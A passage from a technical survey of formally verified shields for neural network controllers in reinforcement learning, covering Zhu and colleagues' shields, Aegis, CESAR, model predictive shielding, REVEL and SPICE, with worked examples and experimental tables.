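which is a kind of energy, changes at the rate −2.94y² and so never rises. V is at most 12.14 anywhere in S₀ and at least 12.5 in every unsafe state. Under the continuous equations, then, P₂ alone keeps the oscillator safe from every permitted start. The loop never asked whether it did, because by then it needed P₂ only for the states that φ₁ had missed. The number of branches in a finished program thus partly reflects the order of the search, and a simpler program may exist.

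### An exact answer for linear systems

Shi and colleagues' system, Aegis, uses a linear model of the environment and a linear program, so the largest invariant can be computed exactly. This invariant, called the maximal output admissible set, contains every state from which the program keeps the modelled system safe forever.

Because everything is linear, each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. The computation starts with the linear inequalities that define the safe states, such as an angle below 30°. It then adds linear inequalities that require the state to be safe after one step, after two, and so on. Before adding each new set, it uses linear programming to check whether any state that meets all the earlier inequalities would violate the new ones. If none would, the computation stops.

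It can stop there because the set is now an invariant. Suppose every state that is safe now and for the next k steps is also safe at step k + 1. If the system moves one step from such a state, the new state is also safe and stays safe for the next k steps, so it is still in the set.

For example, a cart might have to stay within 1 metre of a mark and below 1 metre per second, under a controller that acts every half second. Let x be the cart's position relative to the mark and v its velocity. If the controller stops the cart at the end of the first half second, the cart travels v/2. The only extra requirement is that x + v/2 lie between −1 and 1, and the computation ends after one round. If the controller instead halves the speed each time, the requirement applies to x + v/2, then x + 3v/4, then x + 7v/8, and each round rules out a few more states. The computation never finishes, even though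 a person can see that these expressions approach x + v. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces no shield when the computation does not end, but it ended in all their experiments.

An exact set gives better counterexamples. When Zhu and colleagues' loop finds a starting state outside its invariants, the program may still be safe from that state, as P₂ showed. But the modelled system will become unsafe from any starting state outside the maximal output admissible set, so it makes sense for Aegis to adjust its weights there.

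The method works only if the safe states form a convex region with flat sides. It cannot handle a robot that has to go around a pillar, because the pillar leaves a hole in the region. Zhu and colleagues' earlier method requires the set of valid certificates to be convex, not the set of safe states, and they report a shield for a car that must avoid an obstacle. Shi and colleagues say that the earlier method has the same limitation, but this seems to be a misreading.

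### Proving a set of choices instead of one program

A *control envelope* is a program that specifies when each available action is safe, but not which safe action to take. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) synthesises control envelopes for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The user writes a sketch with the equations of motion, the possible actions and the safety condition, and CESAR fills in the conditions under which each action is allowed.

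One of their examples is a train at position p with speed v that must not pass a point e. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its controller gets to choose again after at most T seconds. CESAR finds that the train can be kept safe if

e − p > v²/(2B)

which says that the remaining track is longer than the braking distance. Braking is then always allowed, and accelerating is allowed if

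e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

The first two terms are the distance the train covers while it accelerates for T seconds, and the last term is its braking distance from the higher speed. With A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 1, a train at 20 metres per second needs 200 metres to stop, and it may accelerate only if it has more than about 230 metres left. It has to brake if it has between 200 and about 230 metres left.

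The formulas keep A, B and T as symbols, where most shields use specific numbers, so one proof covers every train that fits the model. A method that works with a grid of numerical states would have to treat all three as extra dimensions.

To find these conditions, CESAR treats control as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system safe and the environment determines when each control cycle ends. The states from which the controller can always win form the largest possible invariant, but the tool cannot calculate them directly because the game has no fixed length. It first considers a controller that picks one action and repeats it forever. Choosing to brake while already braking changes nothing, so the repeated cycles can be treated as one continuous period of braking. The tool can solve the equations of motion for that period and use algebra to turn "safe at every moment" into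 a plain inequality. For the train, this simplification excludes no winnable states, because no other action can keep the train safe when braking cannot.

Other systems need a change of action to stay safe. Kabra and colleagues describe a robot in an L-shaped corridor that can only move left or down, at a fixed speed. In the horizontal part, the robot has to go left and then turn down at the right moment, because the passage continues left into a dead end. Repeating one action forever is therefore safe only in the vertical part. When CESAR allows one switch of action, it adds most of the horizontal part to the safe region, provided the robot travels less than the width of the corridor in one control cycle, since otherwise it might overshoot the turn. Allowing a second switch adds nothing.

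CESAR took between 14 and 49 seconds on each of eight problems, and KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, confirmed all eight results. Six of the envelopes were optimal, meaning that no safe envelope could allow more, although Kabra and colleagues tested this by hand. Optimality matters because an envelope that declares no state controllable trivially satisfies the definition but is useless. The main obstacle to larger problems is the algebra, because the computation it requires can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula.

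*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to CESAR that lets the environment make hostile moves. In one problem, the car ahead may brake suddenly. In another, a surgeon may push a robotic tool with any force, and the controller must damp the movement enough to keep the tool within set limits. The successor solved five such problems in 21 to 233 seconds each, and CESAR could solve none of them. However, its generality makes it less effective on some problems. On 25 problems in which a quadcopter had to reach a target among obstacles, it solved 17 and ran out of time on eight, while an older tool designed for problems with fixed numbers solved all 25.

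### What the proofs assume

All these proofs are about equations, and the equations differ from the machine in several ways.

The Euler steps in Zhu and colleagues' model can underestimate or overestimate growth. If a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own size, it grows by a factor of 1.01005 in 0.01 seconds, but one Euler step of that length gives 1.01, so a system proved safe in the model without a margin for error could still be unsafe. For the Duffing oscillator, the energy V never rises under the continuous equations, but one Euler step from rest at x = 2.5 raises it by about 0.013. A certificate that holds for either the continuous system or the stepped model may therefore fail for the other.

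A proof about individual control steps also doesn't establish that the system is safe between them. Chaubey and colleagues point out that checking a continuous barrier condition only when the controller acts does not guarantee safety in between, and they add a margin to account for this. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, define an invariant so that the system must be back in the set at the end of each control period and stay within the safety limits throughout the period.

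Sum-of-squares programming needs polynomial equations, and the equations of a pendulum contain a sine. A common substitute, x − x³/6, is accurate to within 0.0001 at 23°, but at 90° it gives 0.925 instead of 1. Chaubey and colleagues avoid the approximation by adding sin θ and cos θ to the state as new variables. The rates of change of these variables are polynomials, and sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 relates them. On models of a turning vehicle and a small rotorcraft, this let them certify more states than they could using piecewise approximations with proven error bounds. The extra variables make the polynomials larger, but the approach still took less computation than the finest approximation they tried.

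Hellwig and colleagues warn that rounding errors in the usual numerical solvers could hide a violation, and that no one has formally verified these tools. They therefore have a fast numerical tool find the invariant and return a short piece of evidence for each claim, which KeYmaera X then checks rigorously. The same worry applies to Zhu and colleagues' invariants, which come from a numerical optimiser.

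The proof also holds only while disturbances stay within their bounds. In Zhu and colleagues' lane-keeping task, the curvature of the road counts as a disturbance, so the proof does not cover a bend sharper than the bound.

The proofs also assume that the controller knows the true state. If a sensor is slightly off, the measured state may lie inside the invariant while the real one lies outside. A designer who knows the maximum error can allow for it. In the train example, if the speedometer shows 20 metres per second but may read 1 metre per second too low, the designer has to allow an extra 20.5 metres for braking.

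Aegis also assumes that its linear model, which it estimates from small changes in the inputs around a single state, is accurate over the whole safe region. Shi and colleagues ran the original and estimated equations for 5,000 steps on each of their eight systems and found an average error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. This result is reassuring for those runs, but it does not bound the error throughout the region, as the proof would require. A linear model of a pendulum, for instance, replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself. The two are almost equal near upright but differ by nearly 5% at 30°.

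The proof in Aegis holds only if the linear program is always in control. In use, the network stays in control as long as its command is close enough to the program's, and Shi and colleagues choose the permitted difference by simulation. A series of small differences could carry the system into states that the proof does not cover. When they picked the permitted difference at random, an average of 117 runs in 1,000 were unsafe, even though the same proved program was available as a backup.

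## Overriding the network while it runs

The rule that Zhu and colleagues used for the pendulum turns any proved program into a shield. With π for the network, P for the program and φ for its invariant, it runs as follows at every control step:

1. Use the environment model to predict s', the state that the network's action π(s) would lead to.
2. If s' is in φ, carry out π(s).
3. Otherwise, carry out P(s).

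For example, suppose the Duffing oscillator is at position 2 with velocity 3.3, and the controller acts every 0.01 seconds. This state is inside φ₂, the invariant of the second program P₂, because the polynomial that defines φ₂ is about −10 there. If the network proposes a push of 20, the predicted state is (2.033, 3.380), which is outside φ₂ because the polynomial is about +23. The predicted state is also outside the first invariant, so the shield discards the push and applies P₂. P₂ gives a push of −5.96, which lowers the polynomial to about −41. The shield would have allowed a proposed push of 5, which leaves the polynomial at about −15, even though P₂ would have pushed the other way.

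### From a proof about the program to a guarantee about the pair

The guarantee for the network and program together follows by induction. The system starts in φ, because φ contains all of S₀. Suppose it is in φ at some step. If the shield allows the network's action, the next state is in φ, because the shield has checked that it is. If the shield overrides the network, P chooses the action, and the proof shows that P's actions keep the system in φ. The system therefore stays in φ, which contains no unsafe state.

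The argument makes no assumption about π, so it holds even if the network is badly trained. The program's proof requires that the barrier function E never rise while the program is in control, but the network may raise E as long as E stays at or below zero. If the program has several branches, the network may also move the system back and forth between their invariants. Whenever the shield overrides the network, the current state is in at least one invariant, and the matching branch keeps the system there.

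The guarantee depends on the environment model both in the proof about P and in the prediction at every step. If disturbances make several next states possible, the network's action is safe only if all of them lie in φ, so a shield that checked only the most likely one would lose the guarantee.

### The 2019 experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested the rule on 15 simulated control systems, running each one 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The shields prevented every violation. In seven systems the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows the other eight, and its last two columns give the average number of steps each system took to settle.

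| System | Unsafe runs without shield | Interventions | Added running time | Steps, network with shield | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
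| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator (18 variables) | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The pendulum needed 65 interventions in five million decisions, while the oscillator needed 93,703, or almost 2%, because its network often swung back and forth across the safety limit.

The program alone would have been just as safe as the shielded network but slower to settle, taking nearly three times as long for the cart-pole. The difference is much smaller for some of the easier systems, such as a DC motor that settled in 11.9 steps with the shielded network and 12.2 with the program.

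Zhu and colleagues attribute the oscillator's high overhead to its many interventions, but the main cause is probably the computation its shield does at every step. Whether or not it intervenes, the shield has to predict the next state and evaluate the polynomial. The seven shields that never intervened still added between 2% and 9% to the running time. The polynomial accounts for a larger share of the computation in the oscillator, because a degree-4 polynomial in 18 variables can have 7,315 terms and the oscillator's network was fairly small.

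Their experiments with the degree of the polynomial support the same conclusion. Raising the degree from 4 to 8 for the self-driving car reduced interventions by only 4%, from 128,851 to 123,671, but raised the overhead from 6.97% to 26.85%. The same change was a better tradeoff for the pendulum because it has only two variables. Interventions fell by 24%, from 40,542 to 30,787, and overhead rose from 7.82% to 8.79%. For the eight-car platoon, going from degree 2 to degree 4 cut interventions by 14% and raised the overhead from 8.36% to 9.19%. All these intervention counts are far higher than those in the main experiments, so they are best compared only with one another.

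### What an intervention count measures

A shield is more *permissive* the less often it overrides safe actions. The number of interventions measures permissiveness only roughly, because that number also depends on the network. A strict shield may never intervene if the network stays far from danger, so the lack of interventions in the seven systems is weak evidence of how permissive their shields were.

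Shi and colleagues therefore also report the share of interventions that were necessary, meaning that the system would otherwise have broken a safety rule. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) measures the share of actions that a shield allows, and compares shields on the same agents, including a greedy one, a timid one and one that acts at random. Using the same agents keeps an agent's recklessness from being mistaken for a shield's strictness.

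### A cheaper rule

Aegis, the system that Shi and colleagues built, does without both the prediction and the polynomial. Its shield for a quadcopter computes the command of the proved linear program,

K = −0.48η − 1.29ω

and compares it with the network's command c. If the two differ by more than a threshold λ, here 0.59, the shield uses K. Otherwise it uses c. For the same quadcopter, the earlier method produces a shield that predicts the next state and then evaluates a polynomial with 15 terms.

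The threshold has to be chosen with care. If it is too small, the shield keeps replacing good commands with those of a weaker controller, and if it is too large, dangerous commands get through. Aegis looks for the λ that minimises

log(V + 1) − V\*/(I + 1)

where V is the number of safety violations, I is the number of interventions and V\* is the number of necessary ones. No formula gives these counts for a particular λ, so Aegis has to run the simulation and count. To keep the number of simulations down it uses Bayesian optimisation, which here fits a statistical model to the scores so far and next simulates the threshold that promises the largest improvement.

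Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on eight control systems, again with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Without a shield, an average of 79 runs in 1,000 were unsafe, ranging from 7 for a four-car platoon to 182 for the quadcopter. Both kinds of shield reduced the number to zero on every system.

| Average over eight systems | Shields by the method of Zhu and colleagues | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
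| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions per 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
| Time to build the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

Aegis reduces time overhead by a factor of 2.2 and interventions by a factor of 1.5. The time savings are fairly consistent across systems, ranging from a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. The reduction in interventions is less even. Almost two-thirds of it comes from one of the two cart-pole systems, where the count fell from 1,941 to 1,133. For the four-car platoon, the count fell only from 18 to 17. The share of interventions that were necessary was 10.2% higher on average.

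The results for speed are less favourable. The networks alone took an average of 13.3 steps to reach a steady state, the networks with Aegis took 23.6, and the linear programs alone took 25.1. The shielded networks were therefore barely faster than using no network. Shi and colleagues describe the slowdown as a tradeoff for safety, but Aegis intervened only 313 times in 1,000 runs, or less than once every three runs, and it is hard to see how so few interventions could slow the system that much.

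### Whether the threshold is proved or only tested

The proof covers only the linear program, so the Aegis shield as a whole has been tested but not proved. Simulation provides the only evidence that the network's permitted deviations are harmless.

Differences within the threshold could still do harm. Suppose a position x has to stay between −1 and 1, the proved program halves it at every step, and the shield intervenes only when the network's command differs from the program's by more than 0.6. If the network's command is always 0.6 too high, the next position is x/2 + 0.6. Starting from 0, the position goes to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, which is unsafe, and the shield never intervenes.

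With a threshold of 0.5, the same system would be safe forever, since x/2 + e cannot exceed 1 if x starts at or below 1. So a threshold can in principle be proved safe by treating the permitted difference as a disturbance and finding an invariant that holds under the worst-case disturbance. Aegis does not do this. A threshold proved safe this way might be smaller than the tuned threshold Aegis uses, and so cause more interventions.

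Safety is not an absolute requirement in the tuning either. Suppose one threshold allows a single violation, and 95 of its 99 interventions are necessary. With natural logarithms, it scores about −0.26. Another threshold allows no violations, but only 20 of its 99 interventions are necessary, and it scores −0.20. Lower scores are better, so the search would select the threshold that allows a violation.

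The test results are still good evidence. If 1,000 independent runs produce no violation, the true failure rate is below about 0.3% per run with 95% confidence, as long as later runs start from states drawn in the same way. That may be enough for some uses, but the induction supports a different kind of claim. Zhu and colleagues' rule takes more computation because it checks where each action leads, and that check extends the proof to the network.

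### Looking ahead for a way back

Both methods do their proofs in advance and must cover every permitted starting state, which becomes harder as the number of state variables grows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) moves most of this work to run time, when only one state has to be checked. The shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to, then simulates a backup controller from that state for up to N steps. If the backup avoids unsafe states and reaches a small region already proved safe, the predicted state is *recoverable* and the shield allows the network's action. Otherwise the backup takes over.

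For the train that must stop before a certain point, model predictive shielding would simulate braking only from the train's next position and speed, instead of deriving a formula for every speed.

The backup has two parts. Near a resting point, such as a robot standing upright, a linear controller keeps the system in a region that Bastani verifies with sum-of-squares programming. Farther away, a recovery controller tries to bring the system to that region. The recovery controller might brake hard, in the case of a car, or it can be a neural network. It needs no proof because the shield relies on it only after simulating its whole path back to safety.

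The safety argument is again an induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield lets the network act, it has checked that the next state is recoverable too. If the backup acts, the system moves one step along a path that leads to safety, so the next state is also recoverable. The network regains control as soon as one of its actions passes the check, even if the system has not reached the end of that path.

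The simulation can take up to N steps for every real one. If the simulation runs out of time, the shield can treat the state as unrecoverable, which is safe because a path back from the current state is already known. Bastani used N = 100 to shield a network that moves a cart to the right while balancing a pole. The shielded cart was always safe but didn't travel as far as it did with the network alone. Without the recovery controller, the shielded cart hardly moved because it could never leave the small region proved safe in advance.

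The induction requires known, deterministic dynamics. Bastani also approximates the cart-pole's equations with polynomials to verify the region around the resting point. He acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly hold for systems approximated this way, but expects the approximation to be accurate enough in practice.

### Why the network tries again

In the eight-car platoon, the network failed in 40 runs without the shield, but the shield intervened 1,080 times. Zhu and colleagues found that all of these interventions occurred in unsafe states. After a correction, the network produced another unsafe action at the next step, and the shield had to keep correcting it for several steps until it reached a state it could handle.

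This is expected of a network that has fixed weights and receives only the current state, because it has no record of being overridden. A correction lasts 0.01 seconds and changes the state only slightly, so the network usually outputs nearly the same action as before.

The cycle can last much longer when the goal is on the far side of an obstacle. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle that had to pass through gaps in two rotating walls. The network headed for the goal, the backup pushed the vehicle back from the first wall, and the network headed for the goal again. In many of their tests, the shield intervened more often as training continued, because the network explored less and took a more direct path into the obstacle. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled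 Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that shields suit temporary obstacles, but that repairing the network and its certificate once is better for permanent ones.

Banerjee and colleagues trace the problem to a backup that takes no account of the task. A car's backup may stop in front of an obstacle when it could safely have steered around it. They measure the loss as *recovery regret*:

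RR = E[b(s) · (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a))]

Here b(s) is 1 if the backup takes over in state s and 0 otherwise, and a is the backup's action. V\*(s) is the largest total reward obtainable from s, and Q\*(s, a) is the largest total obtainable from s if the first action is a. The average is over the states the shielded system visits.

Dynamic model predictive shielding keeps the same test for when to intervene but changes how the shield responds. A planner searches five steps ahead for the actions that earn the most reward, using the network's estimate of the reward beyond that point. It considers only plans that keep every state recoverable, so the chosen plan is as safe as the original backup. The shield takes the plan's first action, or uses the original backup if the planner finds no plan. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions and with unlimited search, the regret shrinks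 exponentially as the planner looks further ahead.

Across eight tasks with moving obstacles, the new shield intervened 76% less often than the original. (The entries in the paper's table average 21.3 interventions per episode for the new shield and 90.4 for the original, which matches the 76%, but the paper's text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1.) In the hardest version of the two-wall task, interventions fell from 239.8 to 24.2 per episode, and the return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. The gain was much smaller for a two-wheeled vehicle among moving obstacles, where interventions fell from 144.9 to 105.2. Part of the improvement comes from training, because the network also learns from the planner's actions.

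Planning took an average of 0.4 seconds at each step where the shield intervened, 40 times the control interval in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. That is too long for controlling a fast machine, though Banerjee and colleagues used unoptimised code and expect to cut this time substantially. The method also needs a perfect, deterministic model.

### Looking ahead with an uncertain model

If the response to an action is partly random, one simulated path back to safety is weak evidence that the system will recover. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to this case. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains that the extension samples many random futures, so its guarantee of recovery is only probabilistic. Shi and colleagues left the extension out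 of their comparison because it occasionally allows unsafe commands.

Sampling is inefficient when failures must be very rare, because it takes many samples to see even one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) calculates the uncertainty directly. Its shield learns the dynamics from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error estimate to each prediction. The shield surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The network may act only if every ellipsoid on the way back lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the backup's invariant.

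The guarantee for an episode comes from adding up the risk of each step. If the chance of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps has at least a 90% chance of being safe. The guarantee also assumes that the learned model's error estimates are sound. Early in training the estimates were unsound, and some violations occurred. By the end of training, Goodall observed no violations in any of ten environments.

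One of the ten was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables that is supposed to hop forward. The shield intervened at every step, and the robot earned 1,000 points, exactly the reward for staying upright. The shield therefore kept the robot safe but was not permissive at all. Goodall blames the linear backup, whose verified region was so small that the network could never leave it and be sure of getting back, and suggests learning a better backup.

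*RECREG* (2026) trains the backup at the same time as the network it protects. A better backup enlarges the set of states in which the network may act freely. But the shield estimates that set using a backup that is still learning, so it may let unsafe actions through early in training.

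## Training the network together with its shield

A network that learns by trial and error can do harm before anyone deploys it. Zhu and colleagues trained their networks first and built the shields afterwards, so nothing kept a network out of unsafe states while it learned, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a real road. A designer can prove a shield before training starts, as Alshiekh and colleagues did, but such a shield does not adapt to what the network learns later. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, show how this can limit performance on a cruise-control task, in which a car must follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. With a fixed shield, the car slowed down earlier than under any other method they tried. Changing the shield during training let the car close the gap faster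 and brake later while still avoiding a crash.

Their system, REVEL, updates the shield in a loop that comes from an earlier method, PROPEL, which looks for good programs and ignores safety.

### PROPEL: improving a program through a network

A program that imitates a finished network can inherit the network's failures. Improving the program directly is also hard. Networks improve by gradient descent, which shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the cost, but a program with "if" statements may have no gradient. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a network to the program:

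h(s) = P(s) + λπ(s)

Here P is the program, π is the network and λ is a small constant. If P sets a car's throttle to 0.6, π outputs 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the car gets 0.65. Each round of PROPEL has three steps:

1. Lift: attach a new network to the current program.
2. Update: hold the program fixed and adjust the network to reduce J(P + λπ), the expected total cost of the mixture. Each adjustment is π ← π − ηλ∇J(P + λπ), where η is the learning rate.
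3. Project: find a program that imitates the mixture, and discard the network.

The projection uses the same imitation loop as the searches that copy a trained network, but its teacher is the mixture, which is only slightly better than the program learning from it.

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five simulated race tracks, with 25 runs on each, starting from a slow hand-written controller that never crashed. On one track, the median lap time fell from 313 seconds to 94, compared with 108 for a program trained to imitate a finished network. That network and the program imitating it each crashed in 24% of runs, compared with 4% for PROPEL's programs. On the longest track, the rates were 92% and 16%. PROPEL's programs also performed better than the networks on tracks they had not been trained on. But PROPEL failed on several tracks when it started from a trained network, so the hand-written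 starting controller probably explains much of its reliability.

### REVEL: renewing the proof during training

REVEL replaces PROPEL's sum with the shield rule of Zhu and colleagues, so h is now the network and program combined under that rule. The invariant φ must hold under a worst-case environment model, which gives every state that an action could lead to. REVEL starts from a hand-written shield with a proof of safety. The lift step trains a new network to imitate P, and the update step changes only the network, so P and φ stay the same and h stays safe. The projection step then searches for a new program that imitates h, limits the search to programs it can prove safe, and computes a new φ to match.

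The verifier therefore never has to analyse a network. Anderson and colleagues report that the leading network verifiers of 2020 could not verify any of their networks within half an hour.

REVEL's programs divide the state space into regions with flat boundaries and use a different weighted sum in each. To refine a program, REVEL cuts one region in two and fits a new weighted sum to each half. To avoid passing through unsafe programs as it does this, it draws a box around the current weights and trims the box until it can prove that every program inside is safe. The proof overestimates the set of reachable states, as many network verifiers do. REVEL then takes one gradient step towards the actions of h, moves the weights back into the box if they have left it, and draws a new box. For example, if a step would take a weight from −1.0 to −1.3 but the box allows only −1.2 to −0.9, the weight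 becomes −1.2 and the next box surrounds that value. The verifier therefore checks only programs near the path of the search.

Each round of the algorithm begins with a network that imitates the new shield, so this network has to relearn anything the old one had learned that the shield cannot express. Anderson and colleagues do not discuss this drawback.

### What the regret bound covers

Anderson and colleagues adapt a theorem from PROPEL about regret, which here means how much more the programs cost, on average, than the best program P\* of the permitted form:

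average of J(Pₜ) over T rounds − J(P\*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ)

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β is their sampling bias, ε is the projection error, the constant L limits how sharply the cost gradient can change, and ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the shield intervenes at a given step. The bound includes ζ because the network learns nothing useful from a step in which the shield chose the action.

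More training shrinks only the 1/T term. For example, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first term is about 0.46 after five rounds and never falls below 0.1. The O hides a constant factor, so these numbers show only the shape of the bound. In the experiments, as Anderson notes, REVEL computed five new shields per run, too few for the bound to be very informative.

The bound also applies to the average shield, whereas the policy REVEL returns includes a network. P\* is the best program, which may be much worse than the best network. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, so that the search cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum, but real control problems may not have this property.

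REVEL's safety depends on φ and the worst-case model, not on any of this. Anderson and colleagues wrote the worst-case model by hand for each task, and their experiments proved safety only for a fixed number of steps.

### What REVEL prevented, and at what cost

The 2020 comparison tested REVEL against two algorithms of that period on ten simulated tasks. DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, had a penalty for violations added to its reward. CPO was designed to limit violations during training. Each broke the safety rules on eight of the ten tasks. On a pendulum with a speed limit, DDPG averaged 92 violations per run and CPO 9,906. REVEL had no violations on any task, as guaranteed by proof.

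This safety seldom reduced performance. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten tasks. On four tasks, it beat a version of itself that never updated the shield, twice by a wide margin. On the other six, the fixed shield would have done about as well with far less computation. On eight of the ten tasks, computing shields took an average of 87% of REVEL's training time. In the worst case, it took seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes.

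### SPICE: learning the environment model as well

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) removes the need for a hand-written model. Its system, SPICE, fits a model to the data it collects and refits the model as training continues. The first round runs without a shield because there is no data yet to fit a model to.

A *weakest precondition* is the least restrictive condition on a function's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. If the function returns x + 1 and the output must be greater than 0, the weakest precondition is x > −1. In SPICE, the function is the environment model, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. SPICE begins with the condition that the next few states are all safe and works backwards one step at a time, until only a condition on the planned actions remains.

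Anderson and colleagues give the example of a car with a speed limit of 1. Its speed changes by v' = v + 0.1a + e, where a is the acceleration and e is an unknown error between −0.01 and 0.01. The car is travelling at 0.9, and SPICE looks two steps ahead. With the worst possible errors, the conditions are

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1, so a₀ ≤ 0.9

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1, so a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8

If the network proposes a₀ = 1, SPICE picks the closest permitted value, which is 0.9 if the car can slow down slightly at the next step (a₁ = −0.1). The paper gives 0.8, which is right only if a₁ cannot be negative. SPICE changes the network's action as little as it can, whereas a shield with a backup program would have switched to a different controller.

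The guarantee is now probabilistic. If the model's error exceeds its stated bound with probability at most δ, the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. For δ = 1% and five steps, that is about 95%. The theorem covers only the steps that SPICE looks ahead, which was five in the experiments, and Anderson's later version adds the condition that a safe plan exists at every step. Looking further ahead sometimes caused more violations, because errors in the model build up with each step until no plan satisfies the conditions. SPICE then falls back on a simple controller that cannot always keep the system safe.

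The table gives the violations during training in the 2022 experiments. CSC-MBPO is the same system as SPICE, except that it uses a neural network to determine which actions are dangerous. Two other tasks had no violations under any method.

| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Obstacle to one side | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle in the way | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
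| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Road in two dimensions | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| The same road with noise | 286 | 37 | 31 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had 73% fewer violations than CSC-MBPO, using a geometric mean over the tasks. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the first two tasks in the table, and the same mean over the other six shows a reduction of only about 8%. SPICE earned about as much reward as CSC-MBPO, and on most tasks nearly as much as CPO.

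SPICE's simple models also limit it to simple systems. On a larger robot task, it could not find a safe action from any starting state. Anderson therefore built a successor, MSSC, which uses neural networks for the model, the danger assessment and the backup. Its shield is no longer a short program that anyone can verify, but on four of the earlier tasks MSSC had 68 violations in total, against 121 for SPICE. All but a few of the 68 came before MSSC had built its first model.

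### Shields that adapt, and policies that learn from failed proofs

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, keep the proof and still let the shield learn. An expert writes a shield that contains unknown quantities and proves it safe once, for every value they could take. At run time the shield narrows down the values from measurements. In one example, a train's brakes do not respond exactly as commanded. A command u produces an acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown numbers (this φ is not an invariant). If full braking is the command −B, the train can count on slowing at a rate of at least

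θ_low·B − φ_high

where θ_low is the lowest value that θ could have and φ_high is the highest value that φ could have. Take B = 1 and a speed of 20 metres per second. If all that the shield knows is that θ is at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.1, it must allow 400 metres for stopping. Once measurements raise the first bound to 0.95 and lower the second to 0.05, it needs only 222. Feng and colleagues require that better knowledge can only make the shield more permissive, so a state that was safe never becomes unsafe. Because the measurements are noisy, the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

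Other recent shields learn more of the model but give weaker guarantees. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, infer hidden properties such as friction while the system runs, and bound the average rate of violations. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a neural model with calibrated error margins, so the training algorithm can include the predicted risk in its objective. VELM, which *Learning to Undo* (2025) summarises, is closer to REVEL. It learns a model as explicit formulas and uses them to verify a safe region, but this may not work for large or very random systems.

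Shielding is becoming easier to use in practice when a model of the environment already exists. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a library that builds shields inside a standard training toolkit, and identifies the environment model as the main thing a user still has to supply.

Verification can also improve the controller itself. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trains a decision tree, tries to verify it, and uses the failures to train it further. It traces each failure back to an earlier state, because once the controller has failed it is too late to learn how to recover, and starts half of the new training episodes from such states. In 53 of 60 runs on a task where a car must climb out of a valley within 200 steps, this turned a tree that had failed verification into one that provably succeeds from every permitted start. On a pole-balancing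 task, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still well short of 200.

König and colleagues also found that a high reward is poor evidence of safety. None of the pole-balancing trees with a nearly perfect reward passed verification for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27 steps. Their verifier rounds outwards, so that tree may not actually let the pole fall at step 28.

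### Does the network come to depend on its shield?

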